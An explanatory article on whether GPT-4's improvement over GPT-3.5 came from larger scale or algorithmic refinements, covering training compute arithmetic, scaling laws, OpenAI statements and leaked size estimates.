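# Model size or algorithmic refinements: what produced the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4?

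## The two models and the two accounts

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece, released by the American company OpenAI on 14 March 2023. It succeeded GPT-3.5, the group of models behind the first version of the chatbot ChatGPT, and scored far higher on most of the examinations and benchmarks for which OpenAI published results. OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3 and the make-up of its training data in 2020, but has not disclosed either for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

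People outside OpenAI have explained the gain in two ways. Some credit scale, meaning a bigger network trained on more text with more computation. Others credit many small improvements to the data and the training procedure, whose effects multiply. Both explanations can be partly right, so the disagreement is about how much each contributed. An estimate of that means little until one has decided what to count and in what units.

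### How a language model is trained

Training text is split into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The network takes in a run of tokens and gives a probability for every possible next token. Its error, called the loss, is the average, over many tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A network that always gave the right token a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30, and raising that probability to one eighth would lower the loss to 2.08. After each batch of text, an algorithm called the optimiser shifts the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that reduces the loss. "Model size" here means only the number of parameters, which is 175 billion for GPT-3.

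This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained the model on conversations in which people wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. People then ranked alternative replies from the model, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, on those rankings. OpenAI used the reward model's scores to train the chatbot further, over several rounds. Using human rankings in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

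Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the final training run. A rule of thumb gives it from two quantities, the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The derivation in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, is short. Passing one token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP. Working backward to find how each parameter should change costs twice as much, 4 FLOP. That makes 6 per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, hence

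6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Some networks use only part of their parameters on any one token. For those, N is the number in use, the active parameters.

D counts tokens processed, including repeats, so it can differ a good deal from the amount of text available. OpenAI's datasets for GPT-3 held about 499 billion tokens, which it used unevenly. Wikipedia, with 3 billion tokens, made up 3% of the training mix, or 9 billion tokens, so the network went through it about three times. The filtered web crawl, with 410 billion, supplied 60% of the mix, or 180 billion, so more than half of it went unused. A different mix would have produced a different and perhaps better model with N, D and C all unchanged. The recipe is everything about a training run except its size, including data choices like these, the architecture, the optimiser and the rest of the training procedure.

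### Which GPT-3.5

"GPT-3.5" refers to a series of models. AIwire (2022) reported in December that OpenAI had created them for distinct tasks and had not released one fully trained GPT-3.5. OpenAI has since taken down the index that listed them, but a copy of the entry at scuttle.klotz.me shows how OpenAI developed them. The base model is code-davinci-002, trained on a blend of text and code. OpenAI trained it on instructions to make text-davinci-002, improved that into text-davinci-003, and then improved that into gpt-3.5-turbo, which it tuned for chat.

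The name GPT-3.5 came later than the first models it covers. When the first two appeared in March 2022, they were described as new versions of GPT-3 and of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, as in the title of Weights & Biases' *New Versions of GPT 3 and Codex via the OpenAI API*. OpenAI's newsletter of late November 2022 still presented text-davinci-003 as a new GPT-3 model. Within days, at the launch of ChatGPT, the company was calling the series GPT-3.5.

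| Model | Available from | Kind | Parameters disclosed | Last listed price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | June 2020 | Base | 175 billion | $20 |
| code-davinci-002 | March 2022 | Base | No | none listed |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | Instruction-trained | No | $20 |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | Instruction-trained | No | $20 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | Chat | No | $1.50 in, $2 out (June 2023 version) |
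| gpt-4 | March 2023 | Chat | No | $30 in, $60 out (March 2023 version) |

The prices, from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, are a faint clue to size. The two text-davinci models of the GPT-3.5 series cost the same as the 175-billion-parameter davinci, which fits a common size without proving it. The turbo model cost about a tenth as much. It may be a much smaller network. It may also be a similar network that OpenAI had learned to run more cheaply, or one that it sold at a thinner margin. (The same list puts the very first turbo version at $15 and $20, which contradicts the tenfold price cut at launch and is probably a misplaced decimal point.)

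The question changes depending on which GPT-3.5 model is compared with GPT-4. The gap between code-davinci-002 and GPT-4 includes everything that post-training added. Text-davinci-003 already had some post-training, so comparing it with GPT-4 leaves out the gains they share. Gpt-3.5-turbo is at least a chat model, like GPT-4, but if it is small, the jump in parameters is larger than the jump between the largest networks OpenAI could train at each date. It would also already include some of what OpenAI had learned by early 2023. Many published comparisons identify the older model only as "GPT-3.5".

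The dates matter too, because refinements take time to accumulate. GPT-4's date is firm. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in an anniversary post in August 2026 that its training ended on 8 August 2022, seven months before release. The date for GPT-3.5 is less certain. OpenAI states that ChatGPT came from a GPT-3.5 model that "finished training in early 2022", but does not say which model, or whether the phrase covers pre-training alone. If code-davinci-002 reached customers on 15 March 2022, the base model must have been finished by then. Some doubt that release date because the March announcement, as it later stood online, mentioned text-davinci-003, which was not public until November. OpenAI must therefore have edited the page, and one forum commenter concluded that it was not conclusive evidence of when code-davinci-002 came out. Others remembered a release in mid-March.

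OpenAI gave June 2021 as the training data cutoff for the GPT-3.5 models, while the copied index has "before Q4 2021". The base model could have been finished some months before early 2022. The two pre-training runs were therefore five to seven months apart if OpenAI's early 2022 date is taken at face value, and conceivably as much as thirteen.

Nobody can now settle such matters by testing the public versions. OpenAI shut down the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the remaining gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo versions to shut down on 23 October 2026. The October shutdown seems to have gone ahead, since the third-party tracker endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* lists both as ended on that day and OpenAI's later list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes them. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated access to a retired model, but most researchers now have to rely on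 what people recorded while the two models were running.

### Scale, refinement and effective compute

Scale means parameters, tokens and training compute together. An algorithmic refinement is a change in data selection, training procedure, optimiser or architecture that gives better results from the same training compute. These definitions let us state each account as a prediction about an experiment.

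On the scale account, most of the gain came from the larger training run, so the GPT-3.5 recipe with GPT-4's training compute would have got OpenAI most of the way to GPT-4. A narrower version attributes the gain to the increase in parameters alone. But if most of the extra compute went to training on more tokens, compute might explain much of the gain and model size little of it.

On the refinement account, most of the gain came from the recipe, so GPT-4's recipe run with only GPT-3.5's compute would have produced most of it. Each improvement could be small. Twenty changes that each make training 10% more efficient together make it 6.7 times as efficient.

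OpenAI has published neither experiment, and outsiders can't run them without the training recipes. Outsiders can only estimate the two contributions separately and compare them, which requires a common unit.

The usual measure is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from refinements, relative to some reference recipe. Suppose a new model has 8 times the training compute of an old one and a recipe that is twice as efficient. If the old model's effective compute is 1 unit, the new model's is 16, a gain of 15. If the extra compute is counted first, it raises the total from 1 to 8, and the refinements add the other 8 units, a little over half of the gain. If the refinements are counted first, they raise the total from 1 to 2, which is only 1 unit of the 15. Dividing the credit by subtraction therefore depends on the order, which is arbitrary because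 both changes went into the same run.

Logarithms remove the problem because they turn a product into a sum. A factor of eight is three doublings, a factor of two is one, and their product, sixteen, is four. Three quarters of the gain therefore comes from compute and one quarter from refinements, whichever is counted first.

There is a second reason, which comes from scaling laws, the fitted formulas that give loss as a function of the size of the run. Filan, in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, went through a common form of the law with Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI:

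L = L₀ + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L₀ is the loss that no amount of scale removes, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Each doubling of N shrinks the second term by a fixed fraction, and each doubling of D shrinks the third by its own fixed fraction, whatever the starting size. It therefore makes sense to measure increases in scale as multiples. Test scores can jump or flatten as the loss falls, so three quarters of the effective compute does not translate into three quarters of the points gained on an exam.

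A scaling law also holds only for the recipe used in the experiments behind it. Sevilla's example was the "Chinchilla" law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to one closely specified way of building and enlarging a network. Refinements depart from that recipe. In his group's statistical work, Sevilla treats them as multipliers on N and D, as though they made the network larger and the dataset longer than they really are, which is where the word "effective" comes from.

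The assumption that refinements leave the exponents α and β unchanged is convenient but possibly wrong. If a refinement changes them, its value depends on the size of the run, a difficulty Sevilla calls "the bane of my existence". Suppose, as a simplification, that the removable part of the loss falls as a power of compute, and that a new recipe has an exponent 10% larger than the old one. At the scale where the two curves cross, the new recipe has no advantage. At a thousand times that scale, it matches the old recipe trained with twice the compute, and at a million times, with four times the compute. Such a refinement has no single efficiency figure, and the two imagined experiments above would give different answers about how much credit it deserves. Sevilla thought it plausible that the transformer, the architecture behind the GPT models, beats older designs only above a certain size,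 but he knew of no systematic study.

Forecasters care about the split because the two inputs have different limits. Sevilla estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the compute needed for a fixed level of performance was falling about threefold a year. On a log scale, compute accounts for 56% of the combined gain. Most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending, since chips improved by only around 35% a year. Nearly all the leading chips come from one designer, NVIDIA, and one manufacturer, TSMC. If GPT-4's gain came mainly from scale, progress should slow when budgets or chip supply stop growing. If it came mainly from refinements, progress can continue on a flat budget, and developers with far fewer chips can reach the same level not long afterwards. The split also matters for how much AI systems could speed up progress if they take over AI research.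 The speedup could be great if ideas are the bottleneck, but much smaller if every idea has to wait for a large, expensive test.

Depending on the disputed date of the GPT-3.5 base model, Sevilla's threefold rate gives a factor of roughly 1.6 (over five months) or 3.3 (over thirteen months). The rate is an average for the field, and OpenAI may have moved faster or slower. But on either date, refinements could outweigh a large increase in compute only if OpenAI did much better than average.

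### Cases that are hard to classify

The definitions do not sort everything cleanly, and some of the awkward cases are ones that matter for GPT-4.

Changing the number of tokens per parameter can count as a refinement, even though parameters and tokens are both usually treated as scale. GPT-3 trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. The same 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP could also train a network of 50 billion parameters on 1.05 trillion tokens, or 21 per parameter. If the smaller network ends with a lower loss, the change is a refinement by definition, since the compute is the same. More often, scale and refinement change together. If the network keeps its 175 billion parameters but trains on 1.05 trillion tokens, compute grows 3.5 times, which is scale. But if GPT-3 had too little text for its size, the new run also divides its compute better, and that part of the gain is refinement. Separating the two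 means estimating what the old proportions would have achieved with the new compute, which requires a scaling law and some trust in it.

Mixture-of-experts models raise a similar difficulty about parameters. In this architecture, some layers consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. With sixteen experts and two in use, the expert layers hold eight times as many parameters as any one token uses. Epoch AI counts only the active experts in its compute formula, which gives such a network about the same training compute as an ordinary one an eighth of the size. Under the definitions used here, any improvement over that smaller network is therefore credited to architecture, even though the total parameter count is eight times as large. This matters because unconfirmed reports describe GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, and the parameter counts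 in circulation are often totals.

Better engineering can make a larger run possible. Compute is also the product of the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large runs. A team that moves from the bottom of that range to the top gets 1.67 times the FLOP from the same machines in the same time. Keeping the cluster running through crashes and power cuts that would previously have stopped it also adds FLOP, in proportion to the time saved. Switching to a less precise number format can have the same effect, and Epoch AI makes no adjustment for it. All of this counts as scale, because it increases the number of operations without changing the result per operation. Yet the engineers would surely call it a set of technical improvements, and an insider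 who attributes a model to many small improvements may have some of it in mind, which makes such a remark weaker evidence for the refinement account than it sounds.

Finally, Sevilla believes, partly from informal conversations with people at AI companies, that access to compute limits the search for refinements, because new techniques have to be tested in experiments, some of them large. Training compute includes only the final run, so the compute used in those experiments isn't counted as scale, while the improvements that came out of them are counted as refinement.

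## What OpenAI said about how GPT-4 was made

Six days after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive, Sam Altman, recorded an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether the leap from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was technical or mainly a matter of alignment, meaning training the model to behave as people want. Altman answered that there had been "a lot of technical leaps in the base model" and that OpenAI was good at "finding a lot of small wins and multiplying them together". He said the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 came from "hundreds of complicated things", though outsiders might suppose it came from one. When Fridman suggested the training and the organisation of the data, Altman agreed and added how OpenAI collects and cleans the data, how it does the training, the optimiser and the architecture.

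The refinement account relies heavily on this answer, but the answer only partly supports it. Fridman had offered a choice between technical work and alignment, so Altman was rejecting the idea that post-training produced the leap. Nobody had asked him yet whether the training run was bigger. GPT-4 could have had both a much bigger run and hundreds of improvements, some of which may have made that run possible. Hundreds of changes could also double the efficiency of training or raise it tenfold, depending on how much each one adds, and Altman did not give a figure for any of them. He was also describing two steps at once, from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, without saying which improvements belonged to which.

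Altman had better support for what he said about post-training. He told Lex Fridman that a base model can already pass tests but is hard to use. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he attributes the appeal of RLHF to ease of use, which matters "even if the base capability was there before". OpenAI similarly wrote on GPT-4's launch page that the model's capabilities "seem to come primarily from the pre-training process" and that it had applied the same RLHF process as with GPT-3.5. OpenAI based this claim on a comparison of the base and finished models on exam questions, which do not cover everything users noticed. It also spent six months aligning GPT-4, partly with lessons from ChatGPT, and credited that work with better factuality and refusals. Altman warned Fridman that the division between alignment and capability is fuzzier than people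 think.

### Altman on size

Fridman then said that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters. Altman joked that he had heard GPT-4 had a hundred trillion, a figure then circulating online, but he gave no real number. He compared the race for parameters to the gigahertz race of the 1990s and 2000s, when people judged processors by clock speed. He said that performance is what matters, and that raising the clock speed is one way to improve it but sometimes causes other problems and isn't always the best way.

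The comparison with clock speeds concerns only parameters. When chip makers could no longer raise clock speeds much, a good part of their later progress came from putting more transistors and processing cores on each chip, so the number of operations per second kept climbing. The equivalent for a language model would be to keep the same number of parameters but train on far more tokens, which would greatly increase training compute. At most, then, the analogy counts against the version of the scale account that credits parameters alone.

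Altman went further at an event at MIT the next month. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) reports that he thought we were at "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models" and that developers would improve them in other ways. He was happy to reach higher capability with fewer parameters, or with several smaller models working together. The Decoder, a German technology news site, reported that he repeated the clock-speed comparison and no longer considered parameter count a good indicator of performance on its own. These remarks were about future models. If the era of giant models was ending in April 2023, GPT-4 presumably belonged to it, so the remark, read literally, fits the view that GPT-4's gain came from scale better than the view that it came from algorithmic refinements. Meyer, following the news site VentureBeat, also suspected that cost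 was a reason for the remark, since training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million.

The most specific statement about GPT-4's size attributed to Altman predates the model. In 2021 he spoke at an online meetup of about 250 people, mostly from LessWrong, a web forum where AI is a frequent topic. According to one participant's notes, as told in The Decoder's *OpenAI*, he said that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need significantly more computing power. He reportedly added that progress would come primarily from better data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning.

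Under the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, tokens must grow about as fast as compute if parameters barely change, so five times the compute means roughly five times as many tokens. On this plan, OpenAI would have increased scale almost entirely by training on more text.

The second part comes closer than any other statement from OpenAI to ranking the causes, because the word "primarily" puts refinement first. But it is a forecast, no recording of it exists, and the participant removed the notes at the request of Altman, who had wanted a more off-the-record conversation. According to the same notes, Altman expected GPT-4 to handle longer passages than GPT-3, and it did. GPT-3 could take 2,048 tokens, and the launch version of GPT-4 took 8,192. He also expected a text-only model, but GPT-4 accepts images, so OpenAI's plans evidently changed in at least that respect before the model was finished. The leaked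 sizes, if they are right, suggest that the parameter count changed too. Fine-tuning, the third item on his list, did not improve exam scores, by OpenAI's own account. The notes also take GPT-3 as their starting point, so it is unclear from them how much of the planned progress GPT-3.5 would already contain.

In later years Altman talked more about resources. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, he predicted that compute will be "the currency of the future". In *Three Observations*, a blog post of February 2025, he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He listed those resources as chiefly training compute, data and the compute used to run the model, and did not include parameters. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* presented the company's largest chat model so far as a step in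 scaling up both pre-training and post-training. More recently, at Stanford, Altman called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*.

This looks like a change of mind since 2023, but it need not be one. Suppose that each small win multiplies the value of the training compute C by some factor e. Then the logarithm in the blog post becomes

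log(C × e₁ × e₂ × e₃ …) = log C + log e₁ + log e₂ + log e₃ + …

The first term on the right is the contribution of compute, and the others are the small wins. "The log of the resources" and "hundreds of complicated things" are therefore compatible. The dispute over GPT-4 is about how much log C rose between the two models compared with the sum of the other terms. Altman has not given a figure for either, and as far as the public record shows, neither has anyone else at OpenAI.

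His choice of emphasis is weak evidence because he had an incentive for it each time, though he may also have been sincere. In the spring of 2023 competitors were starting to train large models of their own, and Elon Musk had reportedly bought thousands of chips to do so. OpenAI stood to benefit if they believed that chips alone would not be enough. European legislators were also drafting rules for large models, and an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training them, which gave him another reason to play down size. By 2025 he was writing that he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop", and a company seeking such investment benefits if investors believe that money reliably buys intelligence.

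### GPT-3.5 as a test run

A passage on OpenAI's launch page limits the refinement account more than anything Altman said. OpenAI wrote that over the previous two years it had rebuilt its "entire deep learning stack", the software and machinery it uses to train networks, and had designed a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. A year before the launch, it had trained GPT-3.5 as "a first 'test run' of the system". It then fixed some bugs and "improved our theoretical foundations". As a result, it said, GPT-4's training run was unusually stable, and GPT-4 was its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict in advance.

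GPT-3.5 was trained on the rebuilt stack, so it already had whatever improvements the rebuilding had produced by then. Those improvements may help explain why GPT-3.5 was better than GPT-3, but they can't explain why GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5, because both models had them.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that OpenAI's refinements after GPT-3 made GPT-4's training 12 times as efficient as GPT-3's, and that GPT-3.5's recipe was already 6 times as efficient. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 then contributed a factor of 12 ÷ 6 = 2, which is 28% of the whole improvement in the recipe on a log scale. Someone who credited all of Altman's "hundreds of complicated things" to that step would credit it with a factor of 12 instead of 2.

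OpenAI also had little time to develop new refinements between the two runs, though it could have been working on some earlier and left them out of the test run. By OpenAI's dates, the two pre-training runs ended five to seven months apart, or possibly thirteen. But the company had to settle most of GPT-4's recipe before that model's run began. If the run took three months, that left two to four months for new refinements, or ten at most.

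The argument has other gaps. The "test run of the system" may have tested the software and the supercomputer, using data and an architecture different from those planned for GPT-4. The two models certainly differed in some ways, since GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, three months after the June cutoff OpenAI gave for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 could take in images. The bugs could also matter more than their brief mention suggests. If a fault in the new stack had held back GPT-3.5, fixing it would count as a refinement, possibly a large one, even if the fix took only a week. However, OpenAI linked the fixes to stability and predictability and did not mention test scores. A run with fewer interruptions also completes more operations in the same time, and that gain would count as scale.

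"Theoretical foundations" could mean many things. It may refer to a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. DeepMind published such a rule, the Chinchilla law, in March 2022, which by most accounts of the dates was between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 training runs. OpenAI has not said whether it changed its proportions in response. If it did, that would be one noticeable refinement, which doesn't quite match Altman's description of many small ones.

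Refinements could still explain the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only those made after the GPT-3.5 test run, and OpenAI has described those in about a dozen words. The passage offers only modest support for the scale account. Calling GPT-3.5 a test run suggests that the main run was larger, as one would expect, but OpenAI did not say how much larger.

### What OpenAI withheld and whom it credited

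In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published alongside the model, OpenAI said that GPT-4 is a transformer trained to predict the next token on data from public and licensed sources, and then trained further with RLHF. It declined to give further details about "the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction ...", citing competition and safety. Fortune (2023) quoted Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the AI company Nomic AI, as suggesting that people could now consider the "Open" in OpenAI's name closed. Schmidt complained that the company was disclosing nothing about the contents of the training set.

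OpenAI withheld GPT-4's model size and training compute, which matter to the scale account, as firmly as it withheld the details that matter to the refinement account. Its secrecy therefore does not by itself show that it had valuable tricks to protect, although Altman did tell Fridman that each small win was perhaps "a pretty big secret". If parameter counts were as unimportant as clock speeds, OpenAI would have lost little by publishing GPT-4's.

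OpenAI did disclose one data choice, which was to include part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's pre-training data. If GPT-3.5 lacked this data, including it was a change of the kind Altman described. It probably helped GPT-4 on GSM-8K, but it does little to explain the results on other tests.

At the end of the report OpenAI listed its contributors by team. For pre-training there were six teams besides the core leads:

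| Pre-training team | Names listed | What the work mainly improves |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cluster scaling | 10 | Scale |
| Distributed training infrastructure | 14 | Scale |
| Hardware correctness | 8 | Scale |
| Training run babysitting | 24 | Scale |
| Data | 36 | Recipe |
| Optimization & architecture | 15 | Recipe |

The right-hand column is a rough judgement. The data team presumably found more text, which adds to scale, as well as filtering it better. The "babysitters" watched over the run and may have adjusted the recipe as it went. The first four teams have 56 entries and the last two have 51. Many people appear more than once, including Jakub Pachocki, the overall lead for pre-training, who is on three of the six teams. Of the 18 core contributors, 11 had titles to do with machines and software, such as supercomputing, throughput, uptime and networking, and 7 had titles to do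 with data, optimisation or architecture.

The list supports Altman to a degree. OpenAI had groups working on the data, the optimiser and the architecture, so he was describing actual work. A separate team worked on handling long passages and had its own lead for "attention architecture", which suggests that the architecture was still changing for at least that purpose.

But head counts do not measure how much each kind of work improved the model. One person's idea can matter more than the work of twenty people, and keeping thousands of chips running takes many people even if it adds little to the result. There is also no matching list for GPT-3.5, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of the work was new. Much of it may have been done for the GPT-3.5 test run. The large share of infrastructure jobs also makes it more likely that some of Altman's "small wins" were engineering gains that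 count as scale.

### The case for scale

OpenAI called GPT-4 "the latest milestone in OpenAI's effort in scaling up deep learning" in the first sentence of its launch page. Altman expressed a similar view in part of his interview with Fridman. He said that large language models were "a sort of hated result" in parts of the field because everyone wanted a more elegant way to reach general intelligence, but that OpenAI had been willing to keep doing what worked.

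Outside OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, stated the scale account plainly in "Scale, schlep, and systems", a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She wrote that scale had been "by far the biggest factor" in the progress of language models up to then, and that GPT-4 was bigger than GPT-3.5, which was bigger than GPT-3, and so on back to the first GPT.

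Cotra's view contradicts Altman's less than it seems to, because she defines scale broadly. She includes larger models, larger datasets and more computation, but also "doing all of this more efficiently over time" through changes to architectures, optimisation algorithms and training processes that get more out of each operation. These changes are refinements by the definitions used here, and they overlap closely with Altman's list. She contrasts scale with "schlep", the tedious work of turning a trained model into a useful product through better prompts, fine-tuning, added tools and ordinary software engineering. In effect, she claims that effective compute mattered much more than what developers did with the model after pre-training. Altman said something very similar when he said the leap was in the base model.

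Translated this way, Cotra's statement no longer helps to divide the gain between compute and refinements, because she groups the two together. Her evidence also covers a longer period, from GPT-2, which earned an F-minus on college-level multiple-choice tests, to GPT-4, which earned a B-plus. That period includes the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, in which OpenAI increased the number of parameters more than a hundredfold and published both counts. Scale could account for most of the gain over the whole period and still account for less than half of the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

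Cotra cited no source for the claim that GPT-4 is bigger than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had published nothing to support it. The size of GPT-3.5 was also unclear. Cotra thought it was bigger than GPT-3, but Fridman had told Altman that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 both had 175 billion parameters, and Altman neither confirmed nor corrected the figure.

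## Estimates of the two models' size and training compute

Public estimates of the scale of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from leaks, calculations based on them and, for one branch of the GPT-3.5 series, measurements of the models' outputs. GPT-4 is usually estimated to have about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3.5 and to have used about eight times as much training compute. But if the leaks are right, GPT-4 used only about 1.6 times as many parameters on each token, and most of the extra compute went into training on more text.

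### The leaks about GPT-4

Shortly after GPT-4 launched in March 2023, the news site Semafor reported that the model had one trillion parameters. In June, George Hotz, a programmer who did not work at OpenAI, said on a podcast that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. In July, SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, published a much more detailed account of the model's architecture, data, hardware and cost. In March 2024, the chip maker Nvidia illustrated the speed of its new processors with a model labelled GPT-MoE-1.8T, where MoE stands for mixture of experts.

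| Source | Date | Total parameters | Further details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor | March 2023 | 1 trillion | – |
| George Hotz | June 2023 | 1.76 trillion | 8 experts of 220 billion |
| SemiAnalysis | July 2023 | About 1.8 trillion | 16 experts, 2 in use per token; about 280 billion active parameters; 13 trillion tokens |
| Nvidia slides | March 2024 | 1.8 trillion | Mixture of experts |

The SemiAnalysis figures are consistent with each other. SemiAnalysis described experts of about 111 billion parameters each and about 55 billion shared parameters that every token passes through. Sixteen experts plus the shared parameters come to 1.83 trillion, and two experts plus the shared parameters come to 277 billion.

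Three of the four totals agree closely, but they may not be independent. Hotz and SemiAnalysis give nearly the same total, but Hotz describes eight large experts and SemiAnalysis describes sixteen smaller ones. Two people who had each seen OpenAI's design would be unlikely to differ on that. It seems more likely that a total of about 1.8 trillion was circulating among engineers and that at least one of the two got the details at second or third hand. Nvidia sold OpenAI its chips and was well placed to know the true figure. By March 2024, however, the number had been public for eight months, and Nvidia could simply have used it as a realistic example for a slide. Semafor's figure probably has a separate origin, since it differs from the others by almost half. It could be a rounded version of the same total or refer to something else.

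The SemiAnalysis account is far more useful than the other three on the question of scale because it is the only one that gives the numbers of active parameters and training tokens. Without those figures, a total parameter count is of very little use for estimating training compute.

### From the leak to an estimate of compute

Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It worked from the training hardware and the length of the run, not from parameters and tokens. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from its database, gives a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ and lists the hardware as 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. One A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the number format usual for training, so the whole cluster could reach

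25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) = 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

At that peak, the cluster would take 31 days to perform 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the 30–50% utilisation typical of large runs, it would take 62 to 104 days. OpenAI had finished the GPT-3.5 base model by mid-March 2022, if the usual release date is right, and GPT-4's training ended 146 days later, on 8 August. That leaves enough time for such a run, but a run half as long would also fit, so the dates are not evidence for this estimate over somewhat smaller ones.

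The rule of six operations per parameter per token offers a second route to the same quantity. With 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, it gives

6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) = 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is within 4% of the hardware estimate. That looks like strong corroboration, but the inputs are not independent. Epoch AI explains that it based its figure on secondhand reporting about the duration and the hardware. The table attributes the 13 trillion tokens to online sources such as SemiAnalysis and adds that OpenAI has not verified them. The close match therefore shows mainly that the leaked numbers are consistent with one another. They would be if they were all true. They would also be if somebody had known a few of them and calculated the rest, which takes a minute with the same formula.

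Epoch AI treats the leak with some caution. It uses the leaked token count to estimate the size of the dataset but leaves GPT-4's parameter count blank. It also grades the entry "Speculative", the lowest of its three main confidence ratings, which nominally means that the true value could be 31 times higher or lower. The rating applies to the least certain value in an entry, which here may be the dataset size. The entry also gives a separate interval for compute, from about 2.6 times lower than the estimate to 2.1 times higher. This is a better guide to what Epoch AI believes about compute than the range implied by the rating, 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it depends on the reports about the hardware being broadly right.

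Some evidence from outside this chain comes from press reports in April 2023, three months before the SemiAnalysis article, that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. If 25,000 chips ran for 62 to 104 days, that is 37 to 62 million chip-hours, and $100 million works out to $1.60 to $2.70 per chip-hour, a believable rental price for an A100. This check is rough because nobody has said whether the $100 million covered only the final run or also the earlier experiments.

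Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated a lower cost for the final run, $40 million. They counted only the electricity and the value that the hardware lost during the run. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. They also found that estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, and that all the computing during a model's development probably amounts to 1.2 to 4 times the final run. The full computing bill might therefore be $48 million to $160 million, a range that includes the reported $100 million. However, the $40 million figure is not separate support for the compute estimate, because Cottier and colleagues took their data on training runs from Epoch AI's database and so expressed the same estimate in dollars.

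Inflection AI, a rival developer, announced in 2024 that its Inflection-2.5 model had used 40% of GPT-4's training compute. It had earlier reported using about 10²⁵ FLOP to train the preceding model. If the newer model used the same amount, GPT-4 used about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the central estimate and well within the interval. But Inflection did not explain how it knew GPT-4's compute, and it could have taken the number from the same public reports as everyone else.

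The estimate for GPT-4 was made without using the model's test scores. For many later models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, Epoch AI inferred the compute from benchmark results, by finding how much compute models with similar scores had needed. An estimate of that kind would be useless for explaining why GPT-4 scored well, since it would be derived from those scores.

The estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training compute warrants moderate confidence. The cost, timeline and hardware all point to a run of about that size, though each leaves an uncertainty of at least roughly a factor of two. The total of 1.8 trillion parameters warrants slightly less confidence. The figures of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens warrant less still, because both come from a single anonymous leak. If the compute estimate is right and one of these two figures is too high, the other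 must be too low.

### GPT-3.5

The public evidence for GPT-3.5 is thinner. The usual figure for its training compute, 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, also comes from Epoch AI's database and is also rated "Speculative". Taken literally, the factor of 31 would put the true value between 8.4 × 10²² and 8.1 × 10²⁵. The bottom of that range is about a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-3, and the top is nearly four times the central estimate for GPT-4. Nobody seriously proposes either extreme, but the rating means the figure is closer to an informed guess than to a measurement.

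The parameter count usually given for GPT-3.5, 175 billion, is GPT-3's. People apply it to GPT-3.5 because the later models were at first labelled GPT-3, the price stayed the same, and Altman did not challenge a remark Fridman made to him about the model's size. None of this is strong evidence.

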